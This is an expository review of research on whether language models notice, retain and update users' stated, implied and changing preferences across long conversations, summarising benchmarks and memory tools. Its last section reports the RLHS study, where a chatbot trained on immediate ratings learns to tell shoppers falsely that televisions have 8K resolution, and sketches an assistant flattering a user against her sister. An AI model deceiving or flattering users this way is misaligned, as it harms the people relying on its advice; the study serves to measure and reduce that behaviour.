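A plain statement of a preference is much stronger evidence. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, tested whether models act on such statements. Their benchmark, PrefEval, has 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later question whose ordinary answer would go against it. In their version of the New Orleans example, the user says that they don't like jazz. The researchers put up to about 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversation between the preference and the question, and had a language model judge the replies.

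The models date from 2024, so their scores are out of date. With ten unrelated exchanges (about 3,000 tokens) between the preference and the question, most models followed the preference less than 10% of the time. The researchers then added a sentence before the question that asked the model to consider the user's earlier preference but didn't restate it. The table gives the share of replies that followed the preference when the user asked about restaurants while travelling.

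| Model | 10 exchanges | 10, with reminder | 300 exchanges | 300, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

Since the reminder contained no information about the preference, Gemini must have been able to find and use the preference after ten exchanges, but didn't do so by default. After 300 exchanges the reminder no longer helped Gemini or Claude, which suggests they failed to retrieve the preference from such a long history. OpenAI's o1-preview could still retrieve it, but rarely did so unprompted.

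Reminders also caused new errors. Some models made up preferences, and Claude 3 Sonnet often declined to answer because it supposedly lacked information about the user. More surprisingly, Claude 3 Sonnet followed the first preference more often when the user stated further preferences on unrelated topics. Zhao and colleagues suspect that stating several preferences draws more attention to each.

### Preferences that users only imply

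Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, varied how users express themselves. Their benchmark, RealPref, has 100 invented users, each with ten preferences that appear in the history in one of four forms:

- a direct statement;
- an explicit mention during a conversation about something else;
- a hint, such as wondering how anyone can face a treadmill every day;
- experiences spread over several conversations, such as trying a gym, giving up and then enjoying a dance class.

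Claude Sonnet 4 scored the replies from 1 to 5 on whether they showed awareness of the preference, fitted it and were useful. Its scores correlated closely (0.88) with a person's on a sample of 100 replies.

GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini followed preferences best, but their scores were lower for explicit mentions than for direct statements, and lower still when users only implied what they wanted. Llama 3.3 70B showed no clear decline across the four forms. Guo and colleagues think that models like this rarely used the preference in any form, so their scores had little room to fall.

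Longer histories lowered the GPT-5 models' scores too, and so did distance alone. Both models did worse when the researchers kept the history at 142,000 tokens but moved most of the unrelated material to the end, after the user had revealed the preference.

RealPref also has 300 preferences that never appear in the history, which a model has to infer from others that do. For example, someone who likes home cooking and hiking, and buys only cruelty-free cosmetics, might want eco-friendly cleaning products. All seven models scored lower on these inferred preferences than on expressed ones. But with a reminder, five of them scored higher on inferred preferences than they had on expressed preferences without one. Their main weakness was failing to look for a preference at all. The two GPT-5 models improved less, so the extra step of inference was an obstacle for them.

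GPT-4.1 generated these extra preferences and the researchers checked that they followed from the others, but no real person held them. Many people who refuse to buy cosmetics tested on animals still buy whatever kitchen cleaner is cheapest, so some of the lower scores may reflect sensible caution about inferring one preference from another.

### Preferences that depend on the context

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 756 cases in which a simulated user's preferences depend on context. For example, a researcher might want to emphasise classical methods when writing with Dr Chen, who has objected to newer ones, and computational methods when writing with Dr Park, who likes them. Each case has eight earlier conversations and a new request. The user states the context, such as the collaborator's name, but reveals the preference only through feedback on the assistant's drafts.

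The model has to identify which preference applies to the new request. GPT-4o then breaks the model's answer and the true preference into separate points and compares them. Precision is the share of the model's points that belong to the true preference, recall is the share of the true preference's points that the model found, and F1 combines the two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 64.6% recall and 49.1% precision, which means about half of what it inferred was wrong or irrelevant.

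In a second task, the model writes a reply and GPT-4o scores how well the reply fits the user's preference, from 1 to 10. Kim and colleagues reran both tasks with only the relevant conversations in the history, and also ran the second task with the preference written out.

| Model | F1, full history | F1, relevant conversations only | Reply score, full history | Relevant conversations only | Preference written out |
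|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.8 | 76.3 | 7.2 | 8.6 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.3 | 70.8 | 7.7 | 9.0 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4o | 43.0 | 65.8 | 6.5 | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 36.2 | 66.5 | 4.9 | 7.0 | 8.8 |

These models can write a suitable reply when they are given the preference. Much of their difficulty is in picking out the relevant conversations, since removing the others raised F1 by 18 to 30 points across the ten models. Much of the remaining difficulty is in interpreting the relevant ones, because even the best model fell well short of a full score when given only those.

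Models differed in how they failed at the two weaker steps. Kim and colleagues read 50 of the worst answers each from DeepSeek-R1 and Llama. DeepSeek-R1 took a preference from the wrong context in 86% of its answers, which is like applying Dr Park's tastes to Dr Chen's paper. Half of Llama's answers only restated what was already obvious from the request.

Some of the feedback may have been unclear to any reader. The team set a fairly low bar for accepting that a conversation expressed a preference: at least one of two annotators had to think it did. They rewrote the cases where neither did.

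### Instructions spread over several messages

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied a case that should be easy to interpret, in which users state every requirement directly. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one example, the user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses two every 15 minutes to melting.

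Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, scores averaged 39% lower when the instruction was split across several turns than when the same models received it whole. When the models received all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95.1% of their whole-instruction score, so splitting the instructions had lost very little information.

The models' scores on their best tenth of runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The models tended to answer before they had enough information, fill the gaps with guesses and then build on those guesses. In a smaller test with two models, splitting an instruction across just two messages caused the problem.

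On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when the user listed the pieces in one message and 59.1 when the user spread them over several. It scored 76.6 when the user spread them out and then restated them all in a final message. That final message contained everything in the list, so the remaining 14-point gap probably comes from the earlier conversation, including the model's own failed attempts.

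Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, call this tendency to stick to earlier reasoning *contextual inertia*. They had GPT-4o trace wrong final answers from several small models, and it attributed 70% to 90% of them to earlier replies. That share is probably too high for conversations in general, because they studied only problems that the model usually solved when it had all the information at once. They also found, without relying on error tracing, that the models' final replies resembled the previous reply about equally closely whether the conversation so far was leading to a right or wrong answer.

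The team then trained models to break the habit. The reward was higher when the final answer was correct, and when the original model would have been likely to write the same reply if given all the information in a single message. Training on maths problems raised Qwen3-4B's score on those revealed in pieces from 77.2% to 90.3%. Its score on code, which wasn't in the training data, rose from 37.0% to 55.2%. CollabLLM, the model trained to ask clarifying questions, did no better than its starting model in a similar test, perhaps because the user in that test was going to reveal everything anyway.

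The training worked about as well without checking the answers. That would be useful for preferences, which have no reference answers to check against. But somebody still has to write the full request in one message, and nobody has that full request when the user only implied the preference.

*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models between May and July 2026 on a benchmark of 209 tasks in Chinese, with 12 to 76 exchanges each. GPT-5.5 came first, meeting every requirement in 41.1% of its replies and scoring 77.2% with partial credit. In one task, the user mentions near the start that there is cat hair all over the sofa. More than 40 messages later, the user asks for ten flowers for the home and names lilies, which are poisonous to cats. In a task of this kind, Grok 4.5 recalled the cat and the danger of lilies but applied the constraint only in part, recommending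 other flowers that are toxic to cats.

The researchers chose these tasks from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty, so 41.1% isn't an estimate of how often models succeed in everyday use. The failures are common, though. In an audit of problem conversations from a large Chinese chatbot, 47.5% matched one of the six kinds of failure the benchmark tests for.

Ye and colleagues also changed who had written the earlier assistant replies. The table gives average scores for 17 model configurations, with partial credit.

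| Task | Model's own replies | GPT-5.5's replies | No assistant replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a fact the user mentioned in passing | 44.3 | 53.4 | 41.2 |
| Combining a plan's many revisions | 61.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |

For plans with many revisions, models did much better with no earlier replies than with their own, which is consistent with contextual inertia. For passing remarks, GPT-5.5's replies helped because they often turned the remark into an explicit rule, such as choosing only plants that are safe for pets. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained the most, rising from 13.8 to 54.3. Acknowledging a preference when it first comes up may therefore make it easier for an assistant to use later. These results come from a single run with one judge, but the differences are large.

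### Long context, training or ambiguity

Length alone can't explain these failures. The histories in CUPID average about 8,200 tokens, and the models tested in PrefEval failed at 3,000 tokens, far less than they can process. Long context explains some further losses. Reminders stopped helping two of the three models in the restaurant test at around 100,000 tokens, and greater distance lowered GPT-5's performance even when the total length stayed the same.

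Training on pooled, mostly short comparisons is a plausible reason that models tend not to check earlier turns for a user's preferences. A labeller who sees one exchange and knows nothing about the user will tend to choose the reply that suits most people. Such a label doesn't reward a model for using a remark the user made three weeks earlier.

The best evidence that training matters comes from Zhao and colleagues, who fine-tuned Mistral 7B on replies it had written when reminded to follow the user's preferences. Tested on new topics without the reminder, the fine-tuned model followed preferences better than the original did with any of the other methods, including retrieval. It was trained on conversations with ten unrelated exchanges but still did well with 70. The original model could already write such replies when reminded, so fine-tuning mainly taught it to do so without a reminder.

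This shows that training can correct the habit, but it doesn't show that preference labels created it. To test that, researchers would have to train two copies of a model, one on pooled short comparisons and one on comparisons by known users with long histories, which none of these studies did. The TurnWise experiments showed that multi-turn training data can help, but those data contained no lasting user preferences.

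Of the possible explanations for models' failures, ambiguous evidence is the hardest to judge. In RealPref, people who read only the relevant conversations picked the option that fitted the user 98% of the time for hints and 96% for experiences. These scores partly reflect easy questions, since Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 56% on the same four-option questions with no conversation, often because the right answer was the odd one out. A true-or-false version is more convincing, because Gemini scored 55% without the conversations, close to guessing, and at least 95% with them. The evidence in the conversations was clear enough, so models that failed with the full history had failed to find or use it.

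But the researchers had adjusted RealPref's conversations until readers could infer the preferences, and nobody edits Dana's messages this way. If she mostly stays silent, even a perfect reader may not be able to tell what she wants, as the weak PRISM results suggest. Benchmarks with clear evidence can't measure how much this matters. Researchers could find out by having both people and models read real users' histories, with permission, and predict the users' next choices.

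### What reminders, retrieval and stored profiles recover

A reminder is the remedy that takes the fewest tokens. In RealPref it added about 35 tokens to a prompt of 147,000, and for the GPT-5 models it worked about as well at that length as giving examples or retrieving past messages. At 247,000 tokens, retrieval worked better. Repeating the instructions themselves also helps, but only modestly. When Laban and colleagues had the user restate everything so far in each new message, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 65.3.

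Retrieval in these experiments means finding the five past exchanges most similar to the new request and showing them to the model again. It works best when the evidence resembles the request. There is little resemblance between a remark about cat hair and a question about flowers, or between Dana's apology for leaving a party and a request about a weekend in New Orleans. In CUPID, a search by topic could easily return the exchange about the paper with the wrong collaborator.

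A stored profile avoids some of this by identifying preferences before they are needed. Guo and colleagues tested Mem0, which extracts notes from conversations and stores them, on histories of 142,000 tokens. They scored awareness of the preference out of 5.

| How the user expressed the preference | Retrieval | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | 4.45 | 4.48 |
| Hint | 3.89 | 4.22 |
| Experiences over several conversations | 3.70 | 4.29 |

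Mem0 helped most where the evidence was scattered. Qwen3-235B wrote the replies for both Mem0 and retrieval, but Mem0 used GPT-5 mini to process its notes, while retrieval used a much simpler model that only measures similarity. Some of Mem0's advantage may come from this difference.

Summaries gave more mixed results in CUPID, where each model condensed the earlier conversations before inferring the preference. F1 rose by 13 points for Mistral 7B, the smallest model, but hardly at all for the strongest ones, and the reasoning models did slightly worse. Most of the gain was in recall. The summaries helped models extract preferences from every conversation, but didn't help them tell which preferences applied.

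Profiles can also make a guess look like a fact. After Dana said nothing about five long answers and complained about one, an assistant might store the note "prefers short answers", although the chance of that was only 46%. It would then treat the matter as settled in later replies. A note that she had complained about one long answer in six would be only slightly longer, and the assistant could still revise its estimate after the seventh.

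## Preferences that change after they were stated

A note that an assistant stores about a user can also become outdated. Suppose Dana says in March that she likes recipes that take all evening. In September she asks what to cook for dinner, and she doesn't like the assistant's suggestion.

She may still love slow cooking, and the assistant suggested a ten-minute pasta because it had lost track of her remark. She may love it only at weekends, so a five-hour stew was wrong for a Tuesday. Or she may have had a baby in June and given up long recipes, in which case the March remark expresses a *superseded preference*, one she no longer holds.

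Reminding the assistant of the remark helps if it forgot, but makes things worse if Dana's preference has changed. If her preference depends on the day, the assistant should keep the remark and note when it applies.

Transcripts rarely show which of these happened, because people talk to an assistant when they need something and seldom say that their tastes have changed. Dana might mention the baby while asking about sleep and say nothing about food. If she then asks for three quick dinners, she may have changed her mind about cooking or just had three busy evenings. If she did change her mind, it could have been in June, when the baby arrived, or in August, when she went back to work. The assistant might even have caused the change by suggesting so much pasta. The transcript is consistent with all of these explanations, so nobody can be certain from it which one is right.

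### Deciding on the change before writing the conversation

Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, get around this by working backwards. They first decide what a simulated user wants and when it changes, then have language models write six months of conversations to match. In the November 2026 version, the user's state at conversation t is a list of K preferences:

$$u_t=(v_{t,1},\dots,v_{t,K}), \qquad u_t=f(u_{t-1},\ell_t)$$

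Each v is the current value of one preference, such as the kind of reply the user wants when upset. The state stays the same until a life event, ℓ, changes part of it. The reward for a reply depends on this state, unlike in ordinary RLHF. The model being tested receives the conversations but not the state. If it still uses Dana's value from March, it will rank replies by what she wanted then.

The generator produces a question as follows:

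1. It links related preferences, for example diet with choice of restaurant.
2. Each life event has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences. When one does, a language model writes an event that would plausibly change two to five linked preferences, along with their new values.
3. A short conversation mentions the event without stating the new values. Later conversations follow the new values and sometimes express them.
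4. When the user hasn't expressed a preference for more than 30 days, the generator can write a request whose best reply depends on it.
5. The model being tested chooses among five replies. One fits the current preference. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old value.

The share of errors that match the user's old preference distinguishes two kinds of failure. If a model no longer tracks the preference at all, its errors should be spread evenly over the four wrong replies, and 25% of them should match the old preference. That share should be higher if the model has retained the old preference without updating it.

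Finally, Li and colleagues had five language models answer each question without the full history, and kept only the questions that all five got wrong. This left 4,245 of 45,006 questions, and 59% of those kept are about changed preferences. The 4,245 questions cover 360 simulated users, whose histories average about 163,000 tokens.

### A question about a radio debate

One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September she talks to the assistant about a breakup, enjoys a comparison with artisans restoring a temple mural, and asks for more stories like that. Over the next two months, her restaurant burns down, the community rebuilds it, and she wins a national heritage award. By late November, according to the generator, she wants step-by-step plans instead of stories.

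In December she is nervous about a radio debate on rezoning her block and asks for "a confidence jolt". The five replies are a story about a lone advocate walking to City Hall, a three-step plan for the debate, some questions to reflect on, several quick tips, and sympathy. The correct answer is the plan, because the story fits a preference that is now outdated.

A model that remembers September but nothing since could reasonably choose the story. The quick tips also seem a good answer to someone who wants a jolt of confidence. The fire moved her towards hearing action steps first, which favours the plan, but a careful reader could still hesitate.

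### A small effect among many errors

Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models, with 52.8% correct. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. The outdated reply made up more than the expected 25% of every model's wrong answers, with an average of 29.2%. Every model was also less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by 2.7 percentage points on average.

These effects are consistent but small. The models got about 75% of the questions on changed preferences wrong, so the effects amount to roughly three extra outdated answers per 100 questions. They also got 72% of the questions on unchanged preferences wrong, so most of the difficulty does not come from preferences changing.

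The excess also depends heavily on which model wrote the conversations. Outdated replies made up 38.2% of errors on questions generated by OpenAI's o3, but only 25.7% on those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% on those from Gemini 3 Flash. The accuracy gap varies less, from 2.5 to 2.9 points across the three. However, the questions about changed preferences differ from those about unchanged ones, and one set may be harder for other reasons.

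Li and colleagues then varied the conditions. The first, third and fourth rows below use the same 981 questions from o3, and the other two use their own sets. All figures are percentages averaged over the 25 models.

| Condition | Correct, unchanged preferences | Correct, changed preferences | Errors that chose the old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 28.9 | 26.0 | 38.2 |
| Preference expressed within the past 14 days | 31.4 | 25.7 | 47.7 |
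| Preferences stated more explicitly | 29.0 | 27.2 | 49.7 |
| Preferences only hinted at | 28.6 | 25.0 | 58.8 |
| Looser filter on questions | 40.3 | 37.9 | 54.3 |

The second row is the best evidence against plain forgetting, because the gap between changed and unchanged preferences roughly doubled even though the histories were shorter and the preference more recent. Outdated answers became more common both when users were more explicit and when they were less explicit, which is harder to explain. Li and colleagues suggest that explicit wording makes the old value more noticeable, while hints make the new one harder to infer.

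The filter is the main reason the scores are so low. If the five filtering models had guessed at random, about a third of the questions would have passed. Only 9.4% did, so models could often pick the right reply from the current conversation alone. In most of the remaining questions, the right reply looks less suitable than some of the others, so a model can score below chance. When Li and colleagues required only three of the five models to fail, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.7%. The 52.8% does not estimate how often an assistant gets a real user's preferences right.

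### What one sentence adds

To find out whether long histories were the problem, the team took 200 questions and kept only the conversations expressing the old preference, the one with the life event, and any that later expressed the new preference. They tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4. In another version, the user adds one sentence after the life event saying which preference has changed and what it is now.

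| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra, correct | Gemini 4, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and a statement of the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Cutting the history from about 117,000 tokens to 5,300 didn't help either model, but the added sentence raised accuracy by 22 and 11 points. An irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox didn't raise GPT-6 Astra's score, but it raised Gemini 4's by 4.6 points, so part of Gemini 4's gain may not come from the added sentence's content.

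This is good evidence that the models often failed to infer the change from what they had read. But GPT-6 Astra was still wrong about half the time after the user told it the new preference. Some of these errors occurred because the model had trouble recognising which reply fits which preference, since both models matched a single reply to its intended value only about 82% of the time. The rest look like the failure to act on plainly stated preferences that Zhao and colleagues found in older models.

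### Whether the designated answers are right

It is fair to fault a model for missing a changed preference only if the change follows from the life event. Li and colleagues therefore gave three annotators the old preference and the user's messages about the event, and asked which of the five values described the user afterwards. A majority chose the designated value on 86.7% of 60 questions, and all three did so on 70%. With only 60 questions, the true majority rate could be anywhere from about 76% to 93%.

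Some questions therefore have doubtful answers, but those questions don't explain the results. On the 42 questions where all three annotators agreed with the designated value, the 25 models still answered only 29.9% correctly, and 29.8% of their errors were outdated replies.

The annotators had an easier task, because they knew which event and which preference to think about. Their agreement also shows only that people expect the same change as the language model that generated it, not that someone whose restaurant burned down would start to prefer action steps.

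### Why memory tools did not help

Selecting relevant messages from a long history, a common approach to personalisation, can make models worse at handling changed preferences. Li and colleagues tried four ways of replacing the history with ten selected messages. On changed preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 52.1% to between 40.3% and 42.8%, and the other four models tested also did worse with every method. Outdated replies rose to between 37% and 47% of errors.

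A request for a dinner idea resembles Dana's remark about slow cooking much more than her message about a baby who won't sleep, so a search is likely to return only the remark. In HorizonBench, a keyword search found the conversation with the life event on 18.5% of questions, while picking ten messages at random would have found it on 22.1%. Finding it might not have been enough, since GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 did no better when they had that conversation.

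GPT-4.1 scored 19.9% with Mem0's stored notes and 19.3% with the full history. The team also had GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 write their own notes from the relevant conversations, telling them to record any preference that had changed and why. Using these notes, GPT-6 Astra scored 21.5% and Gemini 4 scored 42.0%, both worse than when they read the conversations directly. A model that misses a change while reading won't record it, and notes also leave out details that might have helped later.

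*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with a memory tool, on changes that mostly involve facts and routines. In the main example, a user cycles to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. Each of the 400 scenarios has three tests. The first is a direct question about whether the old situation still holds. The second is a request that assumes it does, such as one for a maintenance plan for the user's daily bike. The third is an ordinary request whose answer depends on the new situation, such as one for a plan for this week's commute.

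| System | Recognised the change | Rejected the false assumption | Acted on the change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised a change when asked about it, but complied with most requests that didn't account for it. This matters because people often make requests based on outdated assumptions.

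Existing memory tools mostly stored the old and new evidence side by side. One of them, LightMem, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions but still answered more than half of those questions incorrectly. When new evidence first arrived, LightMem found the matching old memory in 60.5% of cases, but classified only 3.3% of those memories as needing an update.

CUPMEM, Chao and colleagues' prototype, makes this decision as soon as new evidence arrives. It also checks memories about other parts of the user's life, so news of an injury can prompt it to check what it has stored about the user's cycling routine. It then keeps each old memory, replaces it, marks it as out of date, or marks the current situation as unknown. With CUPMEM, GPT-4o mini became much better at resisting false assumptions, but it still acted on changes less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro. CUPMEM also relies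 on a fixed list of things that can change about a person.

The notes in HorizonBench may have failed where CUPMEM succeeded partly because the changes in *STALE* are easier to infer. Almost anyone with a broken leg will stop cycling for a while, but a heritage award needn't change the kind of encouragement someone wants. *STALE* also has doubtful cases. In one, a user who had settled in Portland finds a scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat, and the model is supposed to conclude that the user has moved, although the user could be on holiday.

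An assistant shouldn't simply delete an outdated memory, because a user may later ask what she used to cook. *PACMI* (2026), a method for updating AI agents' memories, scores the use of an old memory as an error only if the reply presents it as current.

### How often people's preferences move

Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and collected 83,024 ratings to set how often life events change preferences in HorizonBench. In each of seven surveys, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, such as their liking for spicy food, on a seven-point scale. They also described a new experience planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences that it might affect. Two weeks later, they reported whether the experience had happened and rated the same six preferences again.

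The main estimate uses 470 experiences that had happened or were under way. For 17.5% of them, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. This figure depends a lot on the threshold, and would be 45.7% at two points and 6.6% at four.

Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many of these shifts the experiences caused. People give different ratings on different days even when nothing has happened. If each rating had a 13% chance of moving three points for unrelated reasons, noise alone would produce the 17.5%. In the cases that met the threshold, an average of 2.6 ratings moved. Independent noise would move about 2.2, so the shifts cluster somewhat, but a bad mood or a rushed survey could also move several ratings at once.

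The dataset allows a partial comparison because participants also rated preferences tied to plans they later cancelled or postponed. Li and colleagues left those plans out of their estimate and don't report how often the ratings changed. If they changed about as often as ratings for plans that went ahead, the experiences probably had little effect. The comparison would still be imperfect because people who cancel plans may differ from those who don't.

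The participants were also unusual, since about 87% worked in data annotation or AI training and nearly all were under 40. Their planned experiences may have little in common with events such as a fire or a new baby. The study helped set only how often and how much the simulated preferences change. A language model selected which preferences each event would change and set their new values.

Taken at face value, the study suggests that most preferences survive most events. Multiplying 17.5% by the average of 2.6 shifted ratings out of six gives about an 8% chance that a given preference moved sharply, excluding cases where only one or all six did. In HorizonBench, 59% of questions concern a changed preference, so a model that keeps relying on what users have told it will look worse on this benchmark than it would with people like those in the study.

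### Changes that pass

Some shifts reverse. Dana may want short replies on a bad evening and long ones again the next day. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* that passing states like this account for much more of the variation between messages than stable traits do. They took three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users, each post from a different forum, and had GPT-4o fill in personality and values questionnaires as if it had written each post. About 74% of the variation in the scores was between posts by the same person, and 26% was between people.

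This is weak evidence about preferences. The scores are a model's estimates of personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk, and any error in an estimate counts as a change of state. Harry and colleagues scored every post in two ways, and the two sets of scores for the same trait were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.06. They also acknowledge that having only three posts per person inflates the share they attribute to stable differences. If they calculated that share from the variance of each person's average, without correction, purely random scores would give 25%.

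Some of the variation is probably real. For example, posts in a forum for people with suicidal thoughts scored higher on neuroticism than posts in a general forum. But we can't tell from the study how much of the 74% is real, let alone whether people's preferences about replies vary as much.

*PACIFIC* (2026) instead proposes using broad personality traits as a steadier guide to what a user will like. That could help with a topic the user has never mentioned, but not with Dana's dinners, because having a baby can change how she wants to cook without changing her personality.

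### When to infer and when to ask

In the biscuit example, a right guess is worth 1, a wrong guess 0.2 and a question 0.9. With these values, the assistant should keep Dana's old preference if the chance that it has changed is below 12.5%, ask her if the chance is between 12.5% and 87.5%, and switch without asking if it is higher.

Suppose that after she mentions the baby, the chance that her taste has changed is 8%, which is probably too low for such a big event. At 8%, the assistant should keep suggesting slow recipes. Suppose also that she is three times as likely to request a quick dinner if her taste has changed as if it hasn't. One such request raises the chance to 21%, and the assistant should then ask whether her taste has changed. If it never asks, it needs four such requests to reach 88%, and that assumes each request is independent evidence.

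When to ask also depends on how harmful a wrong reply would be. If suggesting a bike ride to someone with a broken leg is worth −1 instead of 0.2, asking is better once the chance of a change exceeds 5%. But asking about every preference after every event would be tiresome, because even with an 8% chance of a change, users would answer more than nine times in ten that nothing had changed.

CUPMEM's "unknown" label suits the cases in between. It stops the assistant from relying on the old preference without making it guess a new one. When little is at stake, the assistant can also state its assumption and carry on, for example by giving Dana a slow recipe and offering a quicker one.

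Tests in *PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) suggest that a single correction can recover a lot. Its simulated users develop preferences gradually over many conversations, mostly adding details rather than replacing earlier preferences. The best model given the full history chose the right reply 88% of the time for requests about one area of life and 96% for requests that combined several. These scores aren't comparable with those in HorizonBench, because *PERMA* has no similar filter and many of its wrong options fail for other reasons, such as not completing the task.

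Liu and colleagues also let seven retrieval and memory systems write their own replies and get feedback. For requests about one area of life, the systems satisfied the user with the first reply 46% to 55% of the time, and within two replies 78% to 83% of the time. For requests that combined several areas, the ranges were 20% to 33% with the first reply and 53% to 66% within two. However, the simulated user had a list of the correct preferences and supplied what was missing whenever a reply fell short, while a real user might just give up.

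## Ratings in the moment and judgements made later

A user can correct a reply only if she can see what is wrong with it. She can tell at once that a suggested stew takes too long to cook on a weeknight, but she may not find out that advice was bad until a week later, long after she has rated it.

### Three ways to judge the same advice

Suppose Dana has argued with her sister and asks an assistant for help with a message. The assistant agrees that her sister was selfish and drafts a blunt text. Dana rates the reply five out of five and sends the text. Her score is an *immediate rating*, which she gives before the reply has had any consequences. A week later her sister still hasn't answered, and Dana would now rate the same reply two out of five. That is a *hindsight rating*, which she gives once she knows the consequences. The *outcome* is what happened (here, the sisters aren't speaking),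 whatever Dana thinks of the reply.

| What happens after the argument | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | Are the sisters speaking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana sends the blunt text and her sister stops answering | 5 | 2 | No |
| The same, but the assistant persuades Dana that she is better off without her sister | 5 | 5 | No |
| Dana sends the blunt text and her sister, who already felt guilty, apologises | 5 | 5 | Yes |
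| The assistant suggests waiting a day, and meanwhile their mother makes things worse | 3 | 2 | No |

Nearly all the preference labels described so far are immediate ratings, so they don't reflect the damage when Dana's sister later stops answering her. A hindsight rating doesn't reflect it either if the assistant has persuaded Dana to accept its view. Luck can also make blunt advice look good and patient advice look bad.

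### Rating a forecast

Suppose Dana asks a model for a draft to send her sister, and rates it before her sister has read it. Her rating is a prediction of how useful the draft will be. A draft can earn a higher rating because it is more likely to work, or just because it makes Dana more confident that it will. A reward model trained on her ratings can't distinguish between the two.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, put this formally. Write s for the facts that decide how things turn out, a for what the user does after reading reply y, and U(s, a) for how good the result is for the user. Then, in slightly simplified form,

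$$\text{foresight value}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid y)}\big[U(s,a)\big],\qquad \text{hindsight value}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\big[U(s,a)\big]$$

Here b is what the user believes about the facts after reading the reply, and P is a prediction of the facts that doesn't depend on the reply. An immediate rating tracks the foresight value, which the assistant can raise by changing b.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, but the only one on sale doesn't have it. The shop's chatbot has the specifications. Buying is worth 1 to the shopper if the television has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving is worth 0. If the chatbot gives the true answer, the shopper leaves, expecting 0 and getting 0. If it gives the false answer and the shopper is 90% convinced, the shopper expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, buys the television and gets −1. Training therefore favours the false answer if it uses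 immediate ratings and the true answer if it uses hindsight ratings.

The problem is much smaller when people can check a reply straight away, as with code that either runs or doesn't. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, accept ordinary preference training for such work. They object to its use for relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, where what people want to hear often differs from what helps them.

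### Training on simulated consequences

The obvious remedy, asking people again later, is slow, and it is hard to justify letting them act on bad advice just to find out how bad it was. Liang and colleagues therefore simulated the consequences. In their main setting, a shop's chatbot is given the price and eight features of each of three products. The customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution, but can't see the features. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer and simulated what happened after the purchase.

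1. The simulated customer asks the chatbot about the products and decides which to buy, if any.
2. The simulation reveals whether the purchase meets the requirement.
3. The simulated customer compares two such interactions and picks the better one.
4. The chatbot trains on these choices, either by DPO or with a reward model and reinforcement learning.

For comparison, the team trained the same chatbots on choices made without step 2. The other two settings were restaurant recommendations and advice on courses, and each setting had 11,000 preference pairs.

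The researchers scored each customer's choice by its true utility. A product that met the customer's requirement scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable option. One that didn't scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. When the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. When it trained with simulated hindsight, both rose. In one example, none of the televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer this, but the one trained on immediate feedback said that two of them did.

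Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama 3 8B on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, questioned one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. These choices determined the regret rate.

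| Training | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings are too close to tell the chatbots apart, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the one that told customers the truth. Its honesty also barely reduced customer satisfaction.

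Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. On TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, the average score for avoiding made-up information rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight training and fell to 0.43 with immediate feedback. The sycophancy score moved in the same directions, but only slightly.

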